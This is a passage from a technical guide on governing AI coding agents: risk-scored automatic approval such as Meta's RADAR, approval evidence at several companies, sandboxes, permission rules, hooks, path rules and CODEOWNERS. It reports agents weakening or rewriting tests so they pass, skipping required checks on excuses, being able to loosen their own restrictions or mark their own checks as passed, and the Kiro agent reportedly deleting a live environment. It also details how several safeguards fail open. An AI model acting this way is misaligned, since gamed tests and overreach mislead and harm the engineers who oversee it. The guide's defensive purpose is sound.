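A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. Still, 988 of the 1,000 flagged changes are harmless, and 8 of the 20 incidents come from unflagged changes. If flagged changes accounted for only 42.3% of incidents, the share Abreu and colleagues measured, a flagged change would be about 6.6 times as likely to cause one.

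Engineers can easily learn to ignore a warning that is wrong 99% of the time, especially if it gives no reason. Liu and colleagues therefore highlighted the two blocks in each change that most influenced its score. In changes that had caused outages, these blocks contained 26% of the changed lines and covered the lines responsible 54% of the time. This is about twice as good as reading a random quarter of the change, but a reviewer who read only the highlighted blocks would often miss the fault.

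*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports much better results at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where about 5% of changes have caused incidents. The model caught 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of its flags were correct. The 93% figure depends on the share of risky changes in the test data. If half the test changes had been risky, only about 40% of the model's flags would be correct in everyday use. A team choosing a model should test it on data with the same share of risky changes as it sees in practice.

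### RADAR step by step

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) uses the score to find changes that Meta can merge without human review. The number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and reviewers were falling behind. Agents were responsible for more than 80% of the increase.

RADAR first checks the source of the change. Some bulk edits come from an ordinary program that makes the same kind of edit everywhere, such as replacing one function call with another. People approve the program once, and its changes then skip the score and the AI reviewer. If a language model writes the edits, each one may be different, so each has to pass every check.

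The most detailed rules are for runbooks, saved instructions that tell Meta's coding agent how to do one type of task, such as deleting unused code. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook's changes must have caused no incidents, people must have reverted and rejected few of them, and enough must have merged to judge the runbook. Adams and colleagues don't give the exact limits for reverts, rejections or the number of changes. Each runbook also has a daily cap, set somewhere between 10 and 2,000 changes, which limits the damage if it starts making mistakes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive code.

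Next, RADAR excludes changes to open-source code, code subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and code that requires extra reviews. It does not approve these changes even if their risk score is low, so Meta has kept some rules based on where the code is.

The change then needs a low enough Diff Risk Score. A threshold of P20 means that only the safest 20% of changes qualify, so a lower number is stricter:

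| Threshold | Changes that qualify, out of 1,000 | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| P5 | 50 | Changes by people, by default |
| P20 | 200 | Runbooks and other AI tools not on the approved list |
| P50 | 500 | Runbooks on the approved list, which have strong safety records |

The threshold is strictest for people, probably because a runbook repeats one narrow task and has a track record on it, while a person's next change could be anything. Parts of the company can also set their own thresholds. One has set its threshold for automated changes so loosely that it effectively skips the score and relies on the AI reviewer.

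The AI reviewer reads each change and sorts its contents into safe categories, such as formatting or deleting unused code, and risk signals, such as a logic error or a security hole. It approves the change only if everything is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the reviewer is right when its confidence is 8, which matters because models have accepted a lot of incorrect work in other tests.

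Finally, the change has to pass fixed automated checks. An agent's approved change then waits for a set time before it merges, so a person can still reject it. The delay protects the code only if somebody looks at the change during that time, and RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day.

An edit can pass all these steps and still be wrong. Suppose the online shop used a similar system, and an agent deleted a payment module that no other file seemed to use. Deleting unused code counts as safe. But if the shop's settings file loads that module by name, customers can no longer pay by that method. A test purchase would expose the fault, if the shop had a test for that payment method.

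If a change written by a person passes, its author can merge it at once and have someone review it later. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to skip the later review as well.

### RADAR's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. The reviewed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate. If the other changes caused incidents at the usual rate of about two in a thousand, the reviewed changes caused roughly 21 incidents.

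Meta chose low-risk changes for automated review, so these results don't show that it is safer than human review. Suppose the shop merged spelling corrections unread and sent every refund change to two senior engineers. The unread changes would cause fewer incidents, but only because spelling corrections rarely break anything.

The earlier test of the Diff Risk Score shows how large this effect can be. The lower-scoring half of changes contained 11.5% of the incidents, so its incident rate was about an eighth of the other half's. Human review was standard for both halves, so a difference in review doesn't explain the gap. RADAR selects changes by source, location and what the edit does, as well as by risk score, so we should expect a larger gap even if its AI reviewer catches nothing.

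Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They also report that Meta loosened a threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved about 60% of eligible changes. However, they don't give separate incident rates for the two thresholds, so the results can't show that the looser one was equally safe. They report that the median time changes spent in review was 35% lower than with human reviewers. They also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the time to close a change, but it is unclear what this means, since a time can't fall by more than 100%.

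Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This supports Meta's decision to skip human review for these changes, although the company's own staff made this judgment after the incidents had happened.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomized trial on Meta's riskiest changes. Meta randomly gave about half of 15,794 changes an extra reviewer and a warning before merging. Those changes drew 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The number of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher, while the time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%. The trial did not measure incidents, and an author may be able to lower a change's risk score without making the code safer.

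Meta could run a similar trial on low-risk changes by having people review a random half of the changes that pass RADAR. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, it would need about 5,800 changes in each group, fewer than RADAR handles on a busy day. Incidents are so much rarer that detecting a doubling from 4 to 8 per 100,000 changes would take almost 600,000 changes in each group. Most companies could never run a trial that large, so they have to rely partly on reverts and on faults that reviewers find.

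### The rule of three

Smaller companies often report that their automatically approved changes have caused no incidents. By the rule of three, if *n* changes cause no incidents, we can be 95% confident that the true incident rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. A company with 300 incident-free changes could therefore still have a true rate near 1%.

The rule comes from asking how high the rate could be before a clean record would become very unlikely. If each change has a chance *p* of causing an incident, the chance of no incidents in *n* changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

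(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With a true rate of 1%, for example, 300 changes would all go well about 4.9% of the time.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can't conclude that the operation is safe, because the true death rate could be as high as 10%.

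Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the messaging company Customer.io had no production incidents in its first 500 AI-approved changes. The true incident rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), three times Meta's average for all changes. Even 500 randomly picked changes, if they were as risky as Meta's average change, would have had a 37% chance of causing no incidents. To show with the same confidence that a group of changes is safer than Meta's average, a team would need about 1,500 changes without an incident.

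The rule also assumes that the changes are independent and that the team would notice an incident. If an agent makes the same one-line edit in 300 places, those edits are closer to one test than to 300. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on medical harms, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and for how long. Both questions apply to code too, since Debian's weak keys went unnoticed for almost 20 months.

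### Automatic approval at four other companies

At Vercel, which hosts websites, a language model labels each change HIGH or LOW risk (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, 2026). The company began with one large repository that gets more than 400 changes a week. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, divides review among several specialized agents (*AI is approving our pull requests*). Cursor, which makes a coding agent, sells an approval tool and publishes instructions for it, *Assign PR reviewers*, with five levels of risk. PagerDuty, an incident-management company, is still collecting evidence (*Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts*, 2026).

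| Company | How it judges a change | What the AI may not approve | Share approved without a person | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | HIGH or LOW risk | HIGH-risk changes, changes to 100 or more files, files with code owners | 58% in one repository | None of 671 reverted |
| Cursor | Five levels of risk | Changes above the team's limit, changes that need a code owner | Not given | Not given |
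| Intercom | Separate checks of purpose, logic, safety and other points | Large changes | 19% | No reverts in a pilot of just over 100 |
| PagerDuty | Ten types of work and five levels of impact | Everything, for now | None | None yet |

Vercel's model rates changes to login, payments, data, security and infrastructure as HIGH, and changes to styling, documentation, tests and features that are still switched off as LOW. It must quote lines from the change as evidence before rating it, and it rates the change LOW if it finds no evidence of risk. That default is poor when the evidence lies outside the changed lines, as it did when removing a sort broke the shop's monthly statements.

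Vercel applies two fixed rules regardless of the model's rating. A change to 100 or more files is always HIGH risk, and a change to a file with a code owner always needs human review. The model rated 92% of security changes HIGH, so the code-owner rule is a useful backup for the other 8% if they are in files that have owners.

Cursor also gives written rules priority over its risk score. Under its published instructions, the agent may approve changes at the two lowest risk levels but must request reviewers for any change to login, billing or permissions. If the risk is unclear, it should lean toward review. Teams can put approval rules in any folder, according to Cursor's documentation, *PR Routing & Approval*. If a change edits those rules, the agent applies the old version to it, so nobody can loosen the rules to get the same change approved.

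The tool can wait for Cursor's separate bug and security reviewers to finish, and it won't approve a change if they report something a person should look at. But if either reviewer skipped the latest version of the change or had not started on it, the tool decides without that reviewer's findings. A team that relies on the security reviewer should make that reviewer's check compulsory in the repository's settings.

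Cursor uses a similar system on its own code, according to *Build agents that run automatically* (Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma). Cursor engineer zakariasson (2026) says in *Agentic codeowners* that rules based only on file paths had left low-risk changes waiting and reviewers too busy to check the dangerous ones properly. Engineers can bypass the system in an emergency by giving a short reason, and Cursor studies these exceptions to find changes that the agent rated wrongly. Neither post gives revert or incident rates.

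The companies disagree about large changes. Intercom's agent refuses them and tells engineers to split them, because small changes are easier to check and undo. North argues that the number of lines is a poor guide to risk. For example, a 3,000-line file regenerated by a program carries almost no risk. Rewind stops automatic review only at about 10,000 lines, because neither a person nor a model can usefully keep track of so much at once. A size limit makes sense for that reason, but a small change still needs its own risk rating.

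### Revert and approval rates

None of Vercel's 671 unreviewed low-risk changes was reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. If the two reverts were equally likely to fall on any of these changes, both would be in the reviewed group about 19% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. Engineers also chose which low-risk changes to send for review, and may have picked the ones that worried them.

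Vercel had planned to stop the experiment if the revert rate reached 5.1%, three times its earlier rate for all changes. This limit was loose for low-risk changes, which had a revert rate of 0.4% when people reviewed them. That rate could have risen tenfold without ending the experiment.

There is better evidence that Vercel's system freed up reviewers. Their average load fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5, and large high-risk changes got a first review after 9 hours instead of about 25. However, the only rollback linked to an incident during the experiment involved a change that the model had rated HIGH and a person had approved.

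Intercom reports that its teams reverted 0.53% of backend changes written by AI and 5.39% of those written by people. This compares changes by who wrote them, not who approved them, so it doesn't show whether AI approval works better than human approval. More than 93% of changes in Intercom's two main codebases now involve agents, and the few that people still write by hand may be unusually difficult.

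PagerDuty uses a different measure, the changeless approval rate, the share of an agent's changes that people approve without asking for revisions. It calculates this rate for each combination of work type and impact. A combination can qualify for automatic approval only if it has enough examples and its rate exceeds a set threshold. PagerDuty acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish excellent code from code that nobody read carefully. Its early results may also be too favorable, because the engineers who try a new tool first tend to believe in it.

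High agreement between AI and human reviewers can be misleading for a similar reason. Vercel's reviewers requested revisions to only 0.9% of the changes labeled LOW, so a program that approved all of these changes without reading them would disagree with the reviewers on only 0.9%. High agreement therefore can't replace a test on known faults.

Dividing changes into small groups also leaves less evidence about each group. PagerDuty has 50 groups, so 3,000 changes divided evenly would give each group only 60. Even if none of the 60 failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 5%. PagerDuty lets teams apply one rule to several groups, which helps if those groups carry similar risks.

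### When to loosen or tighten a threshold

To decide whether to loosen a threshold, a team needs to look at the changes that the new threshold would add. The average for changes that already merge automatically says little about them. The test results from Abreu and colleagues, scaled to 20 incidents in 10,000 changes, show how quickly risk can rise:

| Changes, ranked by risk | Number | Incidents | Incident rate |
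|---|---|---|---|
| Safest 50% | 5,000 | 2.3 | 0.05% |
| Next 40% | 4,000 | 9.2 | 0.23% |
| Next 5% | 500 | 3.2 | 0.64% |
| Riskiest 5% | 500 | 5.2 | 1.05% |

Moving from P50 to P90 would let through 1.8 times as many changes, but five times as many of the changes that caused incidents. The average incident rate would still look low, at about 0.13%, even though the added changes are five times as risky as the original ones.

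Where to stop depends on what review costs and how much it prevents. Suppose a review costs the shop $50, an incident costs $100,000 and reviewers catch a quarter of the faults that would cause one. Review is worth its cost if the chance of an incident without it is higher than

50 / (0.25 × 100,000) = 0.2%

The rates in the table come from changes that people had normally reviewed. If reviewers had caught a quarter of the faults, the rates without review would be about 0.06% for the safest half and 0.31% for the next group. The shop should therefore set its threshold near P50. For code where an incident would cost $1 million, the break-even chance falls to 0.02%, and even the safest half would need review. This calculation leaves out other benefits of review, such as spreading knowledge of the code.

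The shop could then use the measures below. The limits are examples based on the same invented costs and an expected revert rate of 0.4%.

| Measure | Reason to loosen | Reason to tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults in the next group of changes, whether reviewers caught them or not | None in 1,500 changes | Not applicable, since people still review these changes |
| Serious faults found by people in a random sample of automatically approved changes | None in 1,500 changes | A rate clearly above 0.2% |
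| Reverts of automatically approved changes | Not enough by itself | 10 or more in 1,000 |
| Share of all incidents caused by changes with low scores | Not enough by itself | A clear rise above the share in earlier tests |

Ten reverts in 1,000 changes would be a strong warning if the expected rate is 0.4%, because ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Six would be weak evidence of a problem, since six or more would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Faster merging and a higher share of automatic approvals are not reasons to loosen a threshold, because both would also occur if the system approved dangerous changes.

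The random sample is essential because once changes are approved automatically, people stop doing the reviews that first justified automatic approval. PagerDuty plans to sample automatically merged changes for this reason, and suggests occasionally returning whole groups of changes to human review. Rewind reads a sample of its AI reviewer's comments every quarter and compares revert rates for changes approved by AI and by people.

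A team should need less evidence to tighten a threshold than to loosen one. It may take months to collect 1,500 changes without a serious fault, but one incident can be enough to show that a type of change is more dangerous than the team thought. At Meta, for example, a single incident in the previous 60 days makes a runbook ineligible. PagerDuty leaves the decision to engineering leaders, who may also want more human review before a major launch even if nothing has gone wrong.

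A good record also loses some of its value when the shop gives its agent a new model or new instructions, because the last 60 days of results came from the old agent. The shop could go back to P20 until the new agent has built up its own record, and run both agents on the same past changes to see where their edits differ.

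## Limiting what an agent can write to

Under the online shop's tiers, agents may read the password and encryption code but not edit it. The team still needs something to refuse the edit when an agent tries to make one. The options run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Restriction | What enforces it | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Nothing outside the model | Edits the model would have made without knowing the rule | Any edit, if the model ignores or misreads the rule |
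| The agent's permission rules | The program that runs the model | Edits made with the agent's own editing tools | Edits made by other programs the agent starts |
| Checking scripts | The agent program or Git | Whatever the script recognizes | Cases the script misses, and failures of the script |
| Read-only files and sandboxes | The operating system | Writes by any command inside the sandbox | Tools outside the sandbox, and files left writable |
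| Path rules on the code host | The host's servers | Uploads that change a named path | Edits on the developer's computer, and accounts that may bypass the rule |
| Separate repositories and credentials | The server that holds the code or system | Any write the agent's account has no permission for | Harm done through whatever the account can still change |

Written instructions work only if the model follows them. Software outside the model enforces the other limits, so they apply even if the model misinterprets them or no longer has them in its context.

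### Written instructions

Many coding agents read an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md but can read AGENTS.md instead. The shop might use its file to tell agents not to edit the login folder, and to stop and report any task that seems to need a change there.

Written instructions to an agent become part of the model's input, alongside the task. Anthropic's documentation calls them "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends other means for blocking an action. It also says the model follows short, specific instructions more consistently.

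In *GenAI-based development platform*, Richardson (2026) describes a checklist that told Claude Code to run several checks before each commit, and to stop and fix the code if any file it had changed scored below 10 on CodeHealth. The agent often argued that it could leave the problems alone because they were "pre-existing" or acceptable, so Richardson put most of the checklist into a script that runs whether or not the agent follows instructions. This is one developer's experience, but it matches Anthropic's description of instructions as advice.

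Instructions are still worth writing for code that has stronger protection, because they can include the reason for a limit and what to do instead, which the agent can't learn from a blocked edit alone. An agent that reads them before it starts can also avoid building a solution around a forbidden edit.

### Permission rules

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule requires the user's approval, and an allow rule lets the action go ahead without it. The program checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Putting `Edit(/src/login/**)` on the project's deny list stops the agent's editing tools from changing anything in the login folder. According to Anthropic, the prompt and the instruction file can't change what the program allows.

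The deny rule also covers common shell commands that edit files, but not every program the agent might start. If the agent runs a formatter to tidy the layout of every file in the project, the formatter will rewrite the login code despite the rule, because it opens the files itself.

A small mistake can also leave a rule with no effect. For example, Claude Code accepts the rule `Write(/src/login/**)` but never applies it to an edit, because it checks all edits against rules that begin with `Edit`. A team should test each rule by asking the agent to make a harmless edit that the rule forbids.

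Asking the user is weaker than denying, because people who approve many requests in a row may pay less attention to each one. Claude Code now usually starts interactive sessions in "auto mode", in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews many actions. Anthropic warns that this mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts, so they suit Locked code better.

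Developers can usually change the settings on their own computers, but a company can prevent this with managed settings, which take priority over a developer's own rules and the project's. On a computer with neither managed settings nor a company login, an extension the user installs can approve an action that Claude Code's deny rules would refuse.

### Scripts that check an action first

A hook is a script that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work. Before Claude Code edits a file, it can pass the file's path to a hook, which compares the path with a list of protected files. The script then ends with a number called an exit code. Anthropic's guide gives the meaning of each:

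- 2 blocks the edit and sends the script's explanation to the model.
- 0 means the script has no objection, and the ordinary permission rules apply.
- Any other number lets the action proceed and shows an error.

A hook that crashes will therefore usually let the edit through. Anthropic's sample script has a related weakness. It uses a separate program, jq, to extract the file path. If jq is missing, the path comes out empty and matches nothing on the list, so the script exits with code 0 and allows the edit. A safer version would exit with code 2 whenever it couldn't read the path.

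Hooks can also apply conditions that a list of paths can't express. The shop lets agents edit the refund calculation only on tasks that an engineer assigned. A hook could enforce this rule by looking up the task in the issue tracker and blocking the edit if no engineer assigned it.

Git, the version control program that most teams use, also has hooks. A pre-commit hook runs before Git saves a commit, whichever program made the edits, so it could catch the formatter's changes to the login code. But it runs on the developer's computer, where a person or an agent may be able to skip it. For this reason, Richardson repeats some of the checks on GitHub's servers.

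### Read-only files and sandboxes

The operating system can block writes to files marked as read-only. An experimental tool called *donttouch* marks a chosen list of files this way and adds Git hooks and written instructions. But an agent normally runs under the developer's own account, which can usually make the files writable again. The tool's website compares it to a "sign and velvet rope" and says it should not replace code review.

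A sandbox is a stronger boundary, which the operating system enforces on a running program and everything it starts. If the login folder is read-only inside the sandbox, the formatter can't change it. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, while the agent's editing tools follow the permission rules. Claude Code also applies its `Edit` deny rules to the sandbox, so one rule can cover both the editing tools and shell commands.

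According to Anthropic, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox by default if the sandbox can't start. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, usually after a further check. A team that relies on the sandbox can change the first default by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true and the second by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, lets a team set access for each path in a permission profile, a feature still in beta. The profile below, adapted for the shop from the examples in OpenAI's *Permissions*, limits the commands that Codex runs on a developer's computer:

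```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"src/login" = "read"
"src/encryption" = "read"
"tests/invariants" = "read"
".github" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The profile extends `:workspace`, a built-in profile that lets commands write to the project and to temporary folders. The four "read" lines make the login code, encryption code, invariant tests and GitHub configuration read-only. The last line blocks all access to files ending in `.env`, which often contain passwords.

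This profile has no effect if an older setting, `sandbox_mode`, remains in any configuration file that Codex loads. A developer could also choose the built-in profile that removes all local restrictions, unless an administrator limits the choice. In its own company settings, OpenAI allows Codex to run only in read-only mode or a mode that limits writing to the workspace.

A sandbox protects only the files the team configures it to protect. If the whole project is writable, the agent can still change any code in it.

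### Broad read access and narrow write access

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost everything on the computer but write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Within the project, the shop's Codex profile similarly lets agents read the login code but not change it.

Teams commonly limit which files an agent can change but let it read more widely. Reading a file doesn't alter it, and an agent usually needs to read far more files than it changes, including code that depends on what it edits.

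Passwords and access keys are the main exception. An agent that reads the key to the shop's live database may be able to change the database, even if it can't write to any file outside the project. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block, so a team has to list them itself. The team can also mask a credential, so that the command receives a placeholder and a program outside the sandbox substitutes the real value only in requests to approved servers.

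Confidential code is another exception, because coding agents generally send what they read to the company that runs the model. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, notes this and recommends running the AI tools on the organization's own systems for highly sensitive code.

### Path rules on the code host

Limits set on developers' computers work only if every computer has them. A rule on the code host applies to everyone who pushes (uploads) commits to the repository. GitHub's "Restrict file paths" rule rejects a push if any of its commits changes a listed path, whichever tool made the edit. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, the list can have up to 200 entries. These push rules cover only private and internal repositories, so a public project needs a different check.

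GitHub added path exceptions to its push rules as a preview feature in August 2026 (*Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions*, 2026). The shop could use one to block changes to its encryption folder but still accept changes to the documentation inside it.

The engineers who maintain the login code still need to change it, so the shop must let them bypass the rule. GitHub grants this permission to particular roles, teams or apps. An agent that pushes through one of those engineers' accounts gets the same permission, and GitHub can't reliably distinguish its edits from the engineer's.

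The rule is also too strict for Guarded code, such as the refund calculation, because it stops an agent from uploading a proposed change for a person to review. For that code, the shop can restrict merging instead, by requiring a code owner's approval or a passing automated check. On GitHub, the shop should specify which app must report the result of a required check. Otherwise, any person or program with write access can report it, so an agent with that access could mark its own change as having passed.

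### Protecting the rules, tests and release scripts

Many of these limits are set in files in the repository, so an agent that can edit those files can remove its own restrictions, perhaps while trying to fix an error that a restriction caused. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to the agent's settings and hooks, even inside a folder where commands can otherwise write. Anthropic explains that a command that changed those files could give itself more permissions or add a script that runs outside the sandbox. The Codex `:workspace` profile also keeps the agent's configuration folder read-only unless someone overrides this.

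Instruction files are only advice, but they need protection too, because one bad line can affect every later session. OWASP recommends requiring explicit approval for any change to them, including changes by the agent itself.

Claude Code's built-in list of protected paths includes the configuration for several tools that run checks before a commit, but not a project's tests or its GitHub workflows, the files that control automated testing and release. Teams have to protect those themselves.

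Tests need protection because an agent can make them pass without fixing the code. OWASP warns that agents delete failing tests, weaken their checks or rewrite them to accept the faulty result. Suppose a test clicks the refund button twice for a $100 purchase and checks that the refunds total $100, but the faulty code pays $150. If the agent changes the expected total to $150, the test passes and the fault remains.

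The shop can't ban agents from editing tests altogether, because it also wants them to write tests for new code. The Codex profile above locks only the folder of invariant tests. For other tests, OWASP suggests an automated check that flags any change that deletes tests or reduces the number of conditions they check.

Release scripts need protection because they often run with permissions that the agent lacks. For example, the workflow that releases the software may have a key to the live system that the agent doesn't have. If the agent's edit to that workflow is merged, any commands the agent added will run with that key. The same applies to other files that run automatically, such as build scripts and the scripts that run when someone installs a package. GitHub gives workflow files as an example of what to protect with its path rule.

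### Separate repositories and credentials

The strongest limit is to give the agent an account that cannot write to the critical code. Code hosts generally grant write access to a whole repository, so the team usually has to move that code into its own repository. The shop could turn its encryption code into a library in a separate repository that agents' accounts can only read. The host would then reject every push from those accounts, and nobody would have to maintain a list of protected paths in that repository.

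An agent could still use the library incorrectly, or switch the shop to an older version of it with a known flaw. Keeping the library in a separate repository also means that a change affecting both the library and the shop needs two coordinated edits. When researchers tested agents on such tasks, mismatches between repositories were the most common cause of failure. A separate repository is therefore better suited to encryption code that rarely changes than to refund rules that change every month.

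An agent's credentials control its access to live systems. OWASP recommends giving an agent temporary credentials that cover only its current task, and keeping production credentials and deployment keys out of the development environment. OWASP also reports that many developers let agents run with the developer's full permissions and approve their actions automatically.

### The AWS Kiro incident

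In December 2025, a few months before Amazon's retail outages, an agent with an engineer's permissions was involved in a 13-hour outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The *Financial Times* reported the incident, citing four people familiar with it, and GeekWire summarizes the report and Amazon's response. The sources said engineers had let Amazon's agent Kiro change an AWS system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

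Several employees told the newspaper that this was the second disruption in recent months involving AI tools. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon publicly blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. GeekWire identifies the region as mainland China. Amazon said storage, databases and other services kept working, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

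A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role, or set of permissions, that was broader than expected. The spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action by default, and that users choose which actions it can take. They called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

Amazon also called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, not at AWS.

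The two accounts differ mainly over what to blame. In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted or address the reported decision to delete the environment. Neither account makes clear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had configured Kiro not to ask for approval, though the senior employee's description suggests that nobody stepped in.

The agent may have made the outage more likely, even though Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused it. An engineer can have too much access for years without using it, and would probably hesitate before deleting a live system. An agent with that access may try deletion because it looks like a quick fix. A team that gives an agent an engineer's role is relying on the agent to show the same restraint as the engineer.

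Both accounts suggest that the agent should have had a narrower role of its own. If that role had not included permission to delete the environment, AWS would have refused the action whether the mistake was Kiro's or the engineer's. Rules that protect source files would probably not have helped, because the reported action affected a running system.

After the incident, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. If a colleague approves access only at the start of a session, the agent could still delete something later without anyone checking. Requiring approval for each destructive action could prevent this, but only if the reviewer understands what the agent is about to do.

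## Restricting who owns and approves critical code

In the online shop's Guarded tier, agents may edit the refund code, but a code owner has to approve each change before it merges. On GitHub, a team lists the owners of each path in a CODEOWNERS file, and GitHub requests a review from them when a change touches that path. A further setting blocks the merge until an owner approves.

### Matching files to owners

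Suppose the shop's file looks like this:

```
*               @shop/developers
/src/payments/  @shop/payments
/.github/       @shop/leads
*.py            @shop/python
```

The first line makes the whole development team the default owner. The next two give the payment code and the GitHub configuration to smaller teams. An engineer added the last line later so that the Python specialists would see changes to Python files.

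That line took the refund code away from the payments team. If several lines match a file, only the last one counts, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. The refund calculation, `/src/payments/refund.py`, matches the first, second and fourth lines, so the Python team now owns it. Someone who knows Python but not the refund rules can approve an agent's edit, and the payments team won't even get a request. GitHub reports no error, because every line is valid. The shop can fix the file by moving the broad line above the narrower ones:

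```
*               @shop/developers
*.py            @shop/python
/src/payments/  @shop/payments
/.github/       @shop/leads
```

Other mistakes are just as easy to miss:

- A line with a path but no owner removes the protection that an earlier line gave. Anyone with write access can then approve changes to that path.
- `/src/payments/*` covers the files directly inside the folder but not those in its subfolders.
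- GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax. It also assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or lacks write access.

The shop can test the file by opening a pull request with a harmless change to the refund code and seeing which team GitHub adds as a reviewer.

Like Rewind's list of protected paths, the list of owners needs an owner, so the example assigns `/.github/` to the team leads. GitHub uses the list from the branch a change will merge into, so an edit to the list affects only later changes. The `/.github/` line matters even if the shop keeps CODEOWNERS in the main folder. GitHub looks in `.github/` first and uses the first file it finds, so a new file there would override the whole list.

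### Making approval binding

Without further settings, a CODEOWNERS file only requests reviews. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the settings that make approval compulsory, none of which is on by default:

| Setting | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Require review from code owners | Anyone with write access can give the required approval |
| Dismiss approvals when the change is edited | An agent can add code after the owner has approved |
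| Require someone else to approve the latest push | An owner can add code to an agent's change and approve it alone |
| Apply the rules to administrators | An administrator can merge without approval |

Many projects apparently use the file only to request reviews. Lulla and colleagues looked at one recently merged change to an owned file in each of 162 popular projects. A listed owner had reviewed, approved or merged the change in only 65 of them. The researchers did not record which projects required an owner's approval, and they may have missed owners who belonged to a listed team.

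On GitLab, a mistake in the CODEOWNERS file can make a required approval optional. GitLab's *Troubleshooting Code Owners* lists several causes, including a malformed group name and a group that isn't eligible to own code.

CODEOWNERS can't enforce the shop's rule that two owners must approve changes to Locked code, such as the administrator check. If a line names two owners, either one's approval is enough. GitHub has a separate rule, generally available since February 2026, that requires a set number of approvals from a named team for chosen files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of two approvals from the security team for any change to authentication files. The rule can cover up to 15 teams, so the shop could also require one approval from the payments team and one from the Python team for the refund code.

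### The Windows ownership study

The best-known evidence for restricting ownership comes from *Don’t Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality*, a 2011 study of Windows Vista and Windows 7 by Bird, Nagappan and colleagues. They calculated each developer's share of the commits to each binary, one of the compiled files that make up Windows. They classed developers who had made at least 5% of a binary's commits as major contributors and those who had made fewer as minor contributors.

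Binaries with more minor contributors had more failures. The table shows rank correlations from the study, as reproduced in Wilson's (2011) review, *Don't Touch My Code!*. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the binaries by the measure and by failures gives the same order.

| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
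| Minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| All contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Top contributor's share | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |

In three of the four columns, the number of minor contributors predicted failures at least as well as any other measure here. The exception is Windows 7 after release, when many binaries had no reported failures yet. The link between minor contributors and failures remained after the researchers controlled for other known influences on quality.

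The study can't show that keeping minor contributors out would have prevented failures. Failures may themselves bring in minor contributors, as engineers from other teams each make one repair to a binary that keeps failing. A binary that many teams depend on may also have both more outside edits and more ways to fail. The total number of contributors predicted failures almost as well as the number of minor ones, so part of the problem may be how many people edit a binary rather than their lack of experience.

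Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, repeated the analysis on seven open-source Java projects. They also found a correlation, but ownership measures added little to what other measures already predicted, according to a summary by Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*

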